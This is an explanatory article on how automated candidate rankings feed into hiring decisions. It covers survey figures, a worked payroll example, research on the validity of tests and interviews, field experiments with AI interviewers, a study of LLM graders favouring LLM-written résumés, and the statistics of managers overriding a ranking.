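# Automated candidate rankings as aids to hiring decisions

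## How an automated ranking enters a hiring decision

An automated candidate ranking orders job applicants by a score that software computes from their data, such as a CV, answers on a form, a test or a recorded interview. Employers use these rankings mainly when many people apply for few jobs, and mainly at the start of hiring, before anyone at the company has spoken to an applicant. Most employers describe the ranking as a decision aid, meaning that a person considers it but has the authority to decide otherwise. Long before recruiters had software, psychologists studying paper tests asked how far that person should rely on a score and what would justify going against it.

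The ranking often comes as part of an applicant tracking system, the database an employer uses to collect applications and move them from stage to stage. Older rankers compared the words of a CV with those of the job description, so a suitable person who described the same experience differently could rank too low to be noticed. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which proposes screening CVs with a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), gives this as one reason to replace the older rankers.

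AI in recruiting includes much besides ranking, and surveys that separate the two report lower figures for ranking. For *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resource Management* (2025), the Austrian telecommunications regulator RTR commissioned telephone interviews with a representative sample of 701 businesses of 50 or more employees in November and December 2024. Of these, 23% used AI in recruitment, most often to write job advertisements. A quarter of that group, or about 6% of all the businesses, used it to assess or pre-select applicants. The share has probably grown since. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, reports that 27% of organisations in its December 2025 sample used AI in recruiting. SHRM did not weight the sample, and gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. SHRM's *AI HR 2026* explains that the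 27% includes writing job postings and scheduling interviews as well as screening résumés, so it is an upper limit for ranking alone. SHRM also found AI in the HR departments of 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since big employers attract more applications, the share of applicants who are ranked automatically is likely higher than the share of employers who use automated ranking.

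### One vacancy from application to offer

Suppose a company advertises for a payroll administrator, receives 200 applications, and wants to interview ten people and hire one. The hiring process in this example is based on practices that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found when it talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so its report on those talks, *Recruitment rewired*, is good evidence of how the tools work in some companies but weak evidence of how common each practice is.

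Each applicant uploads a CV and answers two yes/no questions, one about the right to work in the country and one about a payroll certificate that the job requires. The trade calls these "kill questions", according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Under a fixed rule, the software ends an application if either answer is "no", and nobody needs to look at it. Here all 200 applicants answer "yes" to both, so all their files go forward.

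Next the software scores each of the 200 applicants from 0 to 100, using their CVs, the job description and weights that the recruiter set beforehand for features such as payroll experience. It sorts the applicants by score and shows the list on a dashboard. The recruiter uses this list to make a shortlist of applicants who pass to the next stage. She could take the top ten, but in this company she reads the 30 highest-ranked files and picks ten. The company rejects the other 190 applicants.

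The hiring manager, who will supervise the new administrator, then interviews the ten candidates. If the company uses a structured interview, the manager asks everyone the same job-related questions and marks the answers against a guide written in advance. Software may be used again here to transcribe the conversation, score the answers or write a summary. Afterwards the manager has each candidate's interview marks and, usually, their score from the CV stage.

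At the offer stage, the software does not need to compute anything new, though the screen may still show each finalist's earlier rank. The manager compares the finalists and chooses one. If that person declines, the manager offers the job to the runner-up or asks the recruiter to go back to the list.

### Where the score comes from

A score of 71 out of 100 can mean quite different things on two rankers, because it depends on what the builders set out to predict and what data they used. Rankers in use fall roughly into three kinds, and some products mix them.

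A trained model is a statistical model fitted to records of earlier candidates. The vendor or the employer pairs these records with an outcome, such as who got hired or how managers rated the new staff after a year, and the fitting procedure finds the combination of features that best predicts that outcome. If the outcome is past hiring, a high score means the applicant resembles the people the company used to choose. If the outcome is managers' ratings, the score reflects what managers praised, which is closer to what the employer wants to know but still an indirect measure of it.

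Ranking models are often trained to predict whatever outcome the company has on record. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes the ranker at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for candidates in a database of over 180,000 CVs. These people have not applied for the job, so the task is a little different from sorting applications. The model predicts how well the text of a CV matches a job advertisement and shows the recruiter the top candidates, which the recruiter may use or skip. Jobindex does not know whether companies hire the people its recruiters contact, so it trained the model on whether those people responded positively or negatively to the suggested job. A high score therefore means roughly that the person would probably welcome the job, which is only indirect evidence that they would do it well. The feedback is also limited, because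 71% of the people contacted in the logs for April 2023 to July 2025 never replied.

The data may also come from outside the application. In the lawsuit *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, applicants allege that a hiring platform used social media profiles, location data and cookies to predict their "likelihood of success" in a role, according to a legal overview on Mondaq. The case is at an early stage.

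In a scored test or recorded interview, all applicants supply new data under the same conditions. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of personality traits that the company considers desirable. This suits young applicants, whose CVs contain little to rank, but the ranking's value depends on whether the company is right that those traits matter for the work. Interview tools score written answers or transcripts for competencies. The ICO also found some that evaluated the language, tone and content of speech to predict personality types, though it saw none that processed biometric data to detect emotion. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes a more experimental design, in which a language model conducts the interview and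 revises its estimate of the applicant on each trait in a scoring rubric as it goes. The estimates converged on the right values, but the applicants were simulated and the researchers had assigned those values to them.

The newest kind is a language model that grades résumés directly. The employer gives it the job description, the criteria and a résumé. The model needs no record of past hires, so it is easy to set up for a job the company has never filled, but the employer may also start using it without checking its grades against how the people hired turned out. *AutoScreen-FW* adds sample résumés to the instructions to show the model what the company considers good, and reports that it remains unclear which samples a company should choose.

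### What the recruiter has on the screen

Any of these rankers can present its result in several forms. In the payroll example, the applicant in 14th place might have a score of 71.

| Form of output | What the recruiter sees | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 71 out of 100 | What 71 implies about work on the job |
| Rank | 14th of 200 | How far she is from her neighbours |
| Pass/fail cut-off at 60 | Pass | All differences among those who pass |
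| Band of similar scores | 70 to 74, with 11 others | Small differences inside the band |
| Recommendation | "Do not invite" | How close the call was |
| Plain summary | "Six years in payroll, none with our software" | Any explicit comparison with others |

If the tenth-placed applicant has a score of 73, two points separate a place on a top-ten shortlist from a rejection. The rank shows that gap as four places, the recommendation shows it as a yes and a no, and only the band shows that the two applicants are about level. Someone or something has selected the facts in a summary, even though it looks the most neutral of the six because it contains no verdict.

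The form of a language model's output also changes its judgement. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models assess 210 résumés for 14 jobs using six forms of output, from a yes/no verdict to a full ranking. The researchers had built known differences in qualifications into the résumés, and experts in the various fields checked the intended order. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. When a model compared two résumés side by side, their order significantly affected which one it selected.

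Software can rank applicants in two ways. It can score each file separately and sort the scores, or it can ask the model to rank several files against one another. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a study with synthetic profiles of freelance software developers, treats these as separate tasks. It scored profiles one at a time, then repeated the analysis with groups of three to see whether the model's logic shifted. An employer who buys a ranking should ask which method produced it, because if the model compared files, an applicant's place may depend partly on the order in which it received them.

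### The several choices inside the final choice

Five parties affect the result. The vendor builds the ranker and often runs it. In the RTR survey, 70% of the Austrian businesses that used AI to assess or pre-select applicants had an outside provider run it, though this group included only 42 businesses. The employer buys the tool and sets the job requirements. The recruiter adjusts the weights and makes the shortlist, and the hiring manager interviews candidates and chooses among them. The applicant supplies the data and seldom learns how the software evaluated it.

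Authority can be divided further. In the design that Roy and colleagues tested, a recruiter may ask for an assessment or an explanation, but only a designated administrator may waive a requirement. The vendor's role may also matter legally. According to the overview on Mondaq, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* on the view that a vendor may count as the employer's agent when it performs delegated hiring functions. The case is still in progress.

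Most of the choosing is over by the time the hiring manager picks a candidate, although people who say "a human makes the final choice" usually mean the manager. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* counts shortlisting someone, recommending them for interview and rejecting them each as a recruitment decision in its own right. By that count, the payroll vacancy involves 200 decisions before the first interview, ten favourable and 190 unfavourable. The manager can choose only among those ten candidates. If the recruiter simply took the top ten in the ranking, the software eliminated 95% of the applicants.

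The recruiter in the example opened 30 files, so 170 people received a rejection from a company in which nobody had read their CV. Some employers build this in. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a system may reject them below a set threshold before a recruiter can review the file. Elsewhere it happens by habit. In a case from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager's training was to review all the scores. In practice the manager starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Most of the employers that the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, and the evidence it saw pointed the other way. The same page sets out an alternative, in which a recruiter goes through every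 candidate's score, profile and answers, with the CVs to hand, before progressing or rejecting anyone. (Whether the law treats a rejection as automated turns largely on this difference.)

The unread files also matter because the software's mistakes there go unnoticed. A manager will probably find out in the interview if an applicant ranked third is weak, but nobody will find out if an applicant ranked 150th is strong, because nobody meets her. A company that judges its ranker by the quality of the people it interviews therefore sees only the mistake of ranking weak applicants too high.

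### Override, adverse impact and validity

An override means choosing a lower-ranked applicant over an available higher-ranked one, or reversing the tool's recommendation to advance or reject someone. For example, the recruiter overrides the ranking if he reads the 14th-ranked applicant's file, notices that she has run a payroll of the same size, and invites her instead of the 10th-ranked applicant. This would not count as an override if the 10th-ranked applicant had already taken another job.

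Adverse impact means that one protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, has a substantially lower selection rate than another. Suppose that 120 of the 200 applicants are men and 80 are women, and that the company rejects everyone who scores below 60. If 60 men and 28 women pass, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's. A ratio below 0.80 is commonly considered unacceptable, a threshold that Kaya and Bogers trace to guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They stress that it is a rule of thumb from American practice. The ratio can also change sharply when few people pass. A shortlist of seven men and three women from the same applicants gives a ratio of 0.64, and replacing one of the men with a woman raises it to 1.

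Validity is the correlation between a score or rating given at hiring and later job performance. It ranges from 1, where performance rises in a straight line with the score, through 0, where there is no straight-line relationship, to −1, where performance falls in a straight line as the score rises. Suppose the company checks the records of five payroll administrators it hired earlier. Their scores at application were 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and after a year their managers rated them 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4 out of 5, respectively. The correlation is about 0.69. Higher scorers tended to get better ratings, although the person who scored 65 got the same rating as the person who scored 80. Five people are far too few to establish anything, and the company can calculate the correlation only for people it hired, because the applicants it rejected have no performance ratings.

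## What a ranking adds and where it stops being informative

How well a hiring procedure predicts performance depends on what the employer learns about applicants and how it combines that information into an overall judgment. Ranking software takes over the combining and sometimes changes what the employer learns. Psychologists have compared ways of combining such information since at least the 1940s, and fixed rules have usually predicted better than people.

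### Why a fixed rule usually beats judgement

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two methods of prediction. In mechanical combination, a formula or other fixed procedure turns the facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, which researchers on hiring often call holistic judgement, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a view.

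Suppose the payroll company gives its finalists a bookkeeping test and a structured interview, both marked out of 100. Anna gets 80 on the test and 50 in the interview. Bea gets 60 on both. A rule that weights the two equally gives Anna 65 and Bea 60. The manager also means to weight them equally, but he remembers Anna's awkward interview and ends up giving it 70% of the weight in her case. That lowers her score to 59 and puts her behind Bea.

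Psychologists can measure this kind of drift. They use a judge's ratings of many candidates to estimate the average weight the judge gave each fact, then check how closely the individual ratings follow those weights. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviews this research and reports that judges often weight the same facts differently from one candidate to the next. A formula built from a judge's average weights consistently predicts better than the judge does. Since the weights are the judge's own, the improvement must come from applying them the same way every time.

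The research that Kuncel and colleagues review finds that judges' ratings typically add little or nothing to what a weighted sum of the same facts already predicts. A judge's departures from the usual weights could in principle reflect insight, and perhaps Anna's awkwardness did reveal something, but where ratings add nothing, the departures act as noise and lower validity. If a rule correlates 0.44 with performance, and a manager's ratings correlate 0.64 with the rule but otherwise vary at random, the manager's validity is the product of the two, 0.44 × 0.64, or about 0.28.

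Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared a rule with expert judgement in predicting job performance. The rule's validity was 0.44 and the experts' was 0.28, although the experts had all the information the rule used and, in many cases, more.

| Outcome | Samples | Fixed rule | Fixed rule, new sample | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
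| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of people also fits chance patterns in that group, so it is somewhat less accurate for a new one. The "new sample" column corrects for this. With that correction, the rule keeps most of its lead in predicting job performance but loses all of it in predicting advancement.

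The database is small, with roughly 1,400 people behind the rule's figure for job performance and 1,200 behind the experts', but the direction of the result is very consistent. Before any allowance for applying the rule to new samples, it had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 graduate students, where the correlation was 0.74 for the faculty's ratings and 0.54 for the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), an earlier review covering human health and behaviour, found a smaller advantage. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. Together, the two reviews suggest that a rule will seldom do worse than a person with the same data and will often do better, by an amount that varies a good deal.

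This is evidence for consistency, which an employer can achieve without AI. Kuncel and colleagues note that using a formula matters much more than which formula it is, so a spreadsheet that adds up test and interview marks gets much of the benefit. They also note that people collect information well and mostly lose accuracy when they combine it. An interviewer's marks can therefore be good inputs to a formula even when the interviewer's overall verdict is a poor substitute for the formula.

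Buying AI doesn't guarantee consistency either. Roy and colleagues found that a language model comparing résumés side by side can change its choice when the résumés swap places. A ranker that does this has the same fault as the manager with Anna and Bea.

Kuncel and colleagues argue that the main components of performance in a job tend to be stable, and that a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat off. They are responding to managers who commonly object that a formula goes stale when the job changes, while a person can adapt. If the job does change, an expert can revise the weights and apply the new ones to every candidate. Employers with few past hires can take weights from published research or from the averaged opinions of several experts.

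### How well tests and interviews predict

A ranking rule cannot make up for poor inputs. For many years the standard reference on how well these inputs predict job performance was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave both cognitive ability tests and structured interviews a validity of 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that selection procedures remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets the old and new estimates side by side.

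| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

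These estimates include a correction for the unreliability of performance ratings, but those of Kuncel and colleagues do not, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

Structured interviews average 0.42, but the last column shows that the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. An employer who runs them carelessly may get little more from them than from an average unstructured interview. The bottom row shows that years of work experience predict almost nothing about how well a person will do, which is a problem for any ranker that rewards long service.

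Most of the revision concerns a problem called range restriction. Suppose the payroll ranker has a validity of 0.4 among all applicants, and the company hires only from the top 5% by score. The people it hires then all have high scores that are close together. When the company later compares those scores with performance, it finds a correlation of only about 0.16, although the ranker is as good as before. Researchers correct for this by scaling the correlation up, which requires knowing how much narrower the spread of scores is among employees than among applicants.

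Researchers usually do not know how much hiring has narrowed the spread of test scores. Sackett and colleagues explain that the correction factors for this narrowing came mainly from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses had instead tested current employees. Their employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them, so the spread of their scores had probably narrowed very little. Earlier researchers applied the same large correction to these studies and so overestimated the validities.

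The new figures are in dispute. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, set out conditions under which range restriction matters among existing employees too. A further reply, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objects that the problem differs by type of test. Among employees, the spread of personality scores averages about 90% of the spread among applicants, while for cognitive tests it is about 70%. After correction, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes about 0.28 for a personality test and 0.35 for a cognitive test.

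Sackett and colleagues accept that the effect can be substantial, but only if the employer originally hired on something that correlates above 0.70 with the test and took at most 10% of applicants. They think it implausible that the average study in the old meta-analyses met both conditions. They also cite a meta-analysis by Griebe and colleagues of 113 studies from this century, which found a lower figure for cognitive tests, 0.23 after correction. The argument is mainly about cognitive tests, and neither side gives an employer much reason to expect 0.5 from any single measure.

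Several measures together can predict job performance better than one. Using the revised figures, Sackett and colleagues calculate a validity of 0.61 for an optimally weighted combination of six measures, including a structured interview, a cognitive test and an integrity questionnaire. Leaving out the cognitive test lowers this to 0.56. Some employers may accept that loss because, of all the methods reviewed, cognitive tests show the largest difference in average scores between White and Black applicants, and so tend to cause adverse impact.

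None of these figures describes a commercial AI ranker. Sackett and colleagues covered only methods that already had meta-analyses, and hoped that comparable evidence would accumulate for automatically scored interviews and similar tools. A vendor's ranker could fall anywhere in the table, including the bottom row, and the employer has to find out where it falls.

### The gain from choosing off the top

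Validity translates directly into expected performance. Put every applicant's score on a standard scale, where 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average. Do the same for later performance. If performance rises with the score in a straight line, the expected performance of any one applicant is the validity multiplied by that applicant's standardised score. Averaging over everyone selected gives the formula:

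**expected performance of those selected = validity × their mean standardised score**

The payroll company shortlists 10 of 200 applicants, or 5%. If scores are normally distributed, the top 5% score about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a validity of 0.4, their expected performance is 0.4 × 2.06, or about 0.82 standard deviations above the average applicant's, which is about the 79th percentile. With a validity of 0.2, the gain is 0.41, or about the 66th percentile. If the company ranked applicants by years of experience alone, which has a validity of 0.07, the gain would be 0.14, compared with an average of zero for ten applicants chosen at random.

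The gain also depends on how selective the employer can be. If only 20 people apply and the company still shortlists ten, their mean standardized score is about 0.8, and a ranker with a validity of 0.4 adds only about 0.3 standard deviations. Ranking therefore helps most when many people apply for few places, which is also when employers mostly use it.

The formula assumes that the company selects candidates in order of score, but the recruiter in the payroll example reads the top 30 files and picks ten. The top 30 have a mean score of about 1.55, so if her picks among them were unrelated to performance, the shortlist would gain 0.62 standard deviations instead of 0.82. Her reading has to make up that difference of 0.2 before it improves on taking the ten highest scorers. It may well do so, since a file can contain relevant facts that the score leaves out, but managers who override test results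 do not always improve on them.

### Neighbours on the list

An average gain of 0.82 is large, but under the same assumptions, ranking first rather than second is only weak evidence that an applicant is the better of the two.

A score predicts only part of an applicant's performance. With a validity of 0.4, the unpredicted part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, compared with 1 without the score. The score therefore removes only about 8% of the uncertainty about any one person.

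The predicted difference in performance between two applicants is 0.4 times the gap between their standardised scores. Each applicant's performance also has a part that the scores don't predict, and the difference between those two parts has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.92, or about 1.30. Dividing the predicted difference by 1.30 and looking up the result in a table of the normal distribution gives the probability that the higher-ranked applicant will perform better.

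Among 200 applicants, the first typically scores about 2.75, the second 2.41, the fifth 2.00 and the median applicant 0. The predicted difference in performance between the first and the median applicant is 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.10. Dividing this by 1.30 gives 0.85, which corresponds to an 80% probability that the first performs better. The first and fifth applicants' scores are 0.75 apart, so the predicted difference is 0.30 and the probability is 59%. The first and second applicants' scores are only 0.34 apart, so the predicted difference is 0.14 and the probability is 54%.

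| Comparison | Gap in standardised score | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st outperforms the median applicant | 2.75 | 65% | 80% | 93% |
| 1st outperforms 5th | 0.75 | 54% | 59% | 65% |
| 1st outperforms 2nd | 0.34 | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| 10th outperforms 11th | 0.05 | 50% | 51% | 51% |

So a ranking separates distant applicants well but neighbours poorly. Better measurement makes comparisons between distant applicants much more reliable but hardly helps with neighbours. Even at a validity of 0.6, roughly what Sackett and colleagues calculate for six measures combined, choosing between the tenth and eleventh applicants is close to tossing a coin. Yet the payroll company interviews the tenth and rejects the eleventh. The applicant in 14th place, two points behind the tenth, has about a 48% chance of being the better administrator.

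An employer who always takes the first applicant over the fifth gains about 0.3 standard deviations per hire on average, which adds up over hundreds of hires. An employer who knows only the scores should follow the ranking. But the predicted difference between first and second is only 0.14 standard deviations, and fairly modest further evidence about either person can outweigh it.

Real scores may separate the leaders even less than this. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, in which the highest scores are somewhat spread out. A ranker that awards points for matching keywords has a maximum score, and strong applicants cluster near it.

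### Adding an interview before the shortlist

If a score cannot distinguish between the candidates near the top, the employer can collect new information about them. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments that tested this. Software built on a language model interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asked follow-up questions, set a short coding task and wrote a report. The report rated each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gave an overall score.

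In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four real technical jobs and 1,108 of them completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each of these candidates either to recruiters who saw the résumé and a keyword-based score or to recruiters who also saw the AI report. Both groups of recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager who did not know which list a candidate came from held the final interview.

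About 46% of the candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the report passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference was 17.5 percentage points, counting no-shows as failures.

The second experiment tested the whole procedure as an employer would run it. A junior software job drew 34,493 applicants, and the researchers assigned about three-quarters of them to a process that began with the AI interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Among those shortlisted, the pass rate was 54% with the AI interview and 34% without it.

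Both estimates are imprecise. The first has a standard error of 8.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 34 points. The second has a standard error of 11.8 points and an interval of about −3 to 43. The 20-point difference in the second experiment reflects 19 passes against 12, a gap of seven people. When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, they got a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raised the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points, but Aka and colleagues acknowledge that the true effects could be much smaller than their estimates. Each recruiter in the first experiment also worked in only one condition, so some of the difference there may reflect differences in recruiters' skill.

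The details of the first experiment make the effect easier to believe. The highest résumé score was 96.5 in all four jobs, and the people shortlisted without the report averaged 92, so the score could do little to distinguish among them. Recruiters who saw the report chose people whose résumé scores were about 5.5 points lower but who were 25 percentage points more likely to be rated at least "Mid-level" on every skill. These recruiters had apparently found capable candidates whom the résumé score would have ranked lower.

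The interviews also cast doubt on some candidates' claimed skills. In the second experiment, the software rated about 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with at least one required skill they had listed. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with 96% of the software's judgements on whether a candidate had shown any proficiency.

The AI ratings seem to help most when the résumé is least informative. Using the platform's past records, Aka and colleagues trained one model to predict the final interview result from conventional information and another to predict it from the same information plus the AI ratings. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen candidate who passed above a randomly chosen candidate who failed, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the ratings raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior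 candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for everyone else. The records cover only candidates whom a recruiter had already advanced, so they don't show how well the ratings would sort a full pool of applicants.

Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, list affiliations with micro1, which runs the platform and developed the interviewer. The blind final interview and random assignment protect against some of the bias this might cause, but a replication by researchers without a stake would be stronger evidence than another result from the same platform. The experiments also covered only junior technical jobs, and nobody tracked how the new employees did on the job. A pass in the final interview is one manager's approval, and how well that predicts performance depends on how well the manager interviews.

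Aka and colleagues estimate that candidates spent about 53 hours for each hour a recruiter saved. Three-quarters of those invited in the second experiment did not complete the AI interview. The researchers found little sign that these people would have done worse in it, and suggest that finishing it mainly reflected motivation to find a job. They also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues (2026) with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, where requiring a recorded, AI-assessed interview cut the share who continued by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. An employer can therefore rank the remaining applicants more accurately but have a weaker pool to choose from.

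Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, also ran a field experiment on what happens when an AI agent conducts structured interviews, this time for customer-service jobs. In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, every candidate has the same AI interview and only the recruiter's access to the result varies. That design, unlike Jabarian and Henkel's, isolates what the report adds to a recruiter's choice. But customer service is much closer to most high-volume hiring than software engineering is, so evidence from both settings is needed before anyone assumes that a gain among junior programmers will carry over.

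### How a score goes wrong

The arithmetic so far takes the validity as given. Several common faults lower it, and the recruiter cannot see any of them in the list.

The score may predict managers' approval instead of job performance. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns to predict whom earlier managers liked, just as the Jobindex model learned to predict who would welcome a job offer. Suppose a ranker's scores correlate at 0.7 with managers' verdicts in unstructured interviews, and those verdicts have a validity of about 0.19. If the ranker predicts performance only through those verdicts, its own validity is 0.7 × 0.19, or about 0.13. The vendor can truthfully advertise the 0.7, but the ten people on the payroll shortlist will be only about 0.27 standard deviations better than the average applicant.

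Training on performance avoids this fault but has another, because only the people a company hired have performance records. Suppose the payroll company used to hire people without payroll experience only when they were outstanding in the interview. In its records, those hires perform as well as the experienced ones. A model trained on the records learns that experience makes no difference, and then gives high scores to inexperienced applicants in general, most of whom are not outstanding. More data of the same kind will not help, because the company never hired ordinary inexperienced applicants and so has no record of how they perform.

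A ranking can also preserve the same gap by determining who gets interviewed. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman treat hiring as a trade-off between choosing people like those who have already done well and trying others to learn about them. Only two past hires from retail give a model little basis for predicting how a shop manager would do in payroll. If its prediction is slightly below the cut-off, the company interviews no shop managers and gets no new evidence, so the prediction stays the same for years, whether or not it is accurate.

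Including a few unfamiliar applicants lowers a shortlist's expected performance only slightly. With a validity of 0.4, replacing the tenth applicant on the payroll shortlist with the thirtieth-ranked applicant lowers expected performance in that place by about 0.25 standard deviations and the shortlist's average by about 0.025. The company learns from this only if it hires some of these applicants and records how they perform.

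Language models that grade résumés introduce a newer bias towards text written by language models, especially text they wrote themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. A model rewrote the summary at the top of each résumé and left the work history, education and skills unchanged. The same model then compared the two versions and chose the stronger candidate. The researchers randomised the order and limited the length of the new summaries so that neither would decide the result.

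The larger models chose the version with their own summary more than 96% of the time. Some of those summaries may have been better, so Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for many features of style and quality. The preference remained large. GPT-4o had an estimated 94% probability of choosing its own version and 6% of choosing the human one, a gap of 88 percentage points. Across the major models the gap ranged from 68 to 88 points, while the smallest model showed no significant preference.

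It is harder to say whether the adjustment captured quality well enough. Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge the résumés, but only 30 pairs for each comparison, with three judges each. The three models tested this way preferred their own version even where people thought the human-written one was as good or better. This casts doubt on the idea that quality explains the models' whole preference, but 30 pairs are too few to measure how much it explains.

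"Self-preference" may also be too narrow a name for the result. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's about 70% of the time. Much of the preference could therefore be for the way language models write in general. Applicants would then not need to guess which model the employer uses, and the people who lose out would mainly be those who write their own CVs.

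To test how this might affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five human-written résumés and rewritten versions of the same five, with four interviews available. Candidates with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, although the paper's introduction gives 15% to 68%. The chart plots the difference between two percentages, so these figures appear to be percentage-point gaps. The gaps were largest in sales and accounting, and accounting is the closest of the 24 occupations to payroll.

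The researchers also tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé reduced the gap from 88 to 48 points for GPT-4o, from 78 to 58 for DeepSeek-V3, and from 84 to 24 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Letting two small models outvote the large one reduced the gaps to 32, 34 and 26 points, respectively. However, a smaller bias does not by itself mean a better shortlist, because a small model that is bad at recognising AI text may also be bad at recognising a good payroll administrator.

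The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may show a larger or smaller effect. An employer can check its own ranker in an afternoon by having a language model rewrite only the summaries of 20 old CVs and scoring both versions. At the payroll company, a two-point shift is enough to move a candidate from 14th place to the edge of the shortlist.

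## What happens when people override the ranking

A recruiter may override the ranking because she notices that the ranker has overrated a polished summary, or that an applicant described the right experience in unusual words. Employers who leave the choice to a person rely on her to do this well. How well people do it on average has to be judged by the later performance of those they hire, and it depends on why they override.

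### Private information or bias

Economists offer two explanations for why a manager overrides a ranking. The manager may have private information, meaning he knows something relevant that the score leaves out. For example, the fifth-ranked applicant may have explained in her interview how she rescued a failing payroll. Or the manager may be biased or mistaken. He may prefer people who share his hobbies, or trust a first impression too much. The two kinds of override look the same to an observer, and the manager may not know which kind he is making.

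But they lead to different results. Suppose the payroll ranker has a validity of 0.4 and the manager is choosing between the first and fifth applicants. On the scores alone, the first should perform 0.30 standard deviations better. Suppose also that the manager's impressions of the applicants are unrelated to the scores but correlate at 0.4 with the part of performance that the scores don't predict. A well-run structured interview could plausibly produce a correlation that high.

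The unpredicted part of performance has a standard deviation of 0.92, and impressions correlate with it at 0.4. Each standard deviation by which the fifth applicant makes the better impression therefore raises their expected performance, relative to the other applicant's, by 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.37. The manager should choose the fifth applicant if their lead on impression exceeds 0.30 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which happens in about 28% of such pairs. If the correlation is only 0.2, the lead has to exceed about 1.6 standard deviations, which happens in 12% of pairs. If impressions carry no information about the unpredicted part, no lead is big enough, and each override lowers performance by 0.30 on average.

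| Manager | Chooses 5th over 1st | Average effect on performance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the ranking | 0% | 0 |
| Some private information (0.2), no bias | 12% | +0.02 |
| More private information (0.4), no bias | 28% | +0.09 |
| No private information, overrides occasionally | 12% | −0.04 |
| No private information, overrides often | 28% | −0.08 |

Two managers can override the ranking equally often with opposite results. Unbiased managers who override more often make better hires because they have more information, while managers who know nothing useful beyond the ranking make worse hires the more they override it. Most managers probably have some information and some bias, so if frequent overriders make worse hires, bias or error is affecting their decisions, but they may still have useful information.

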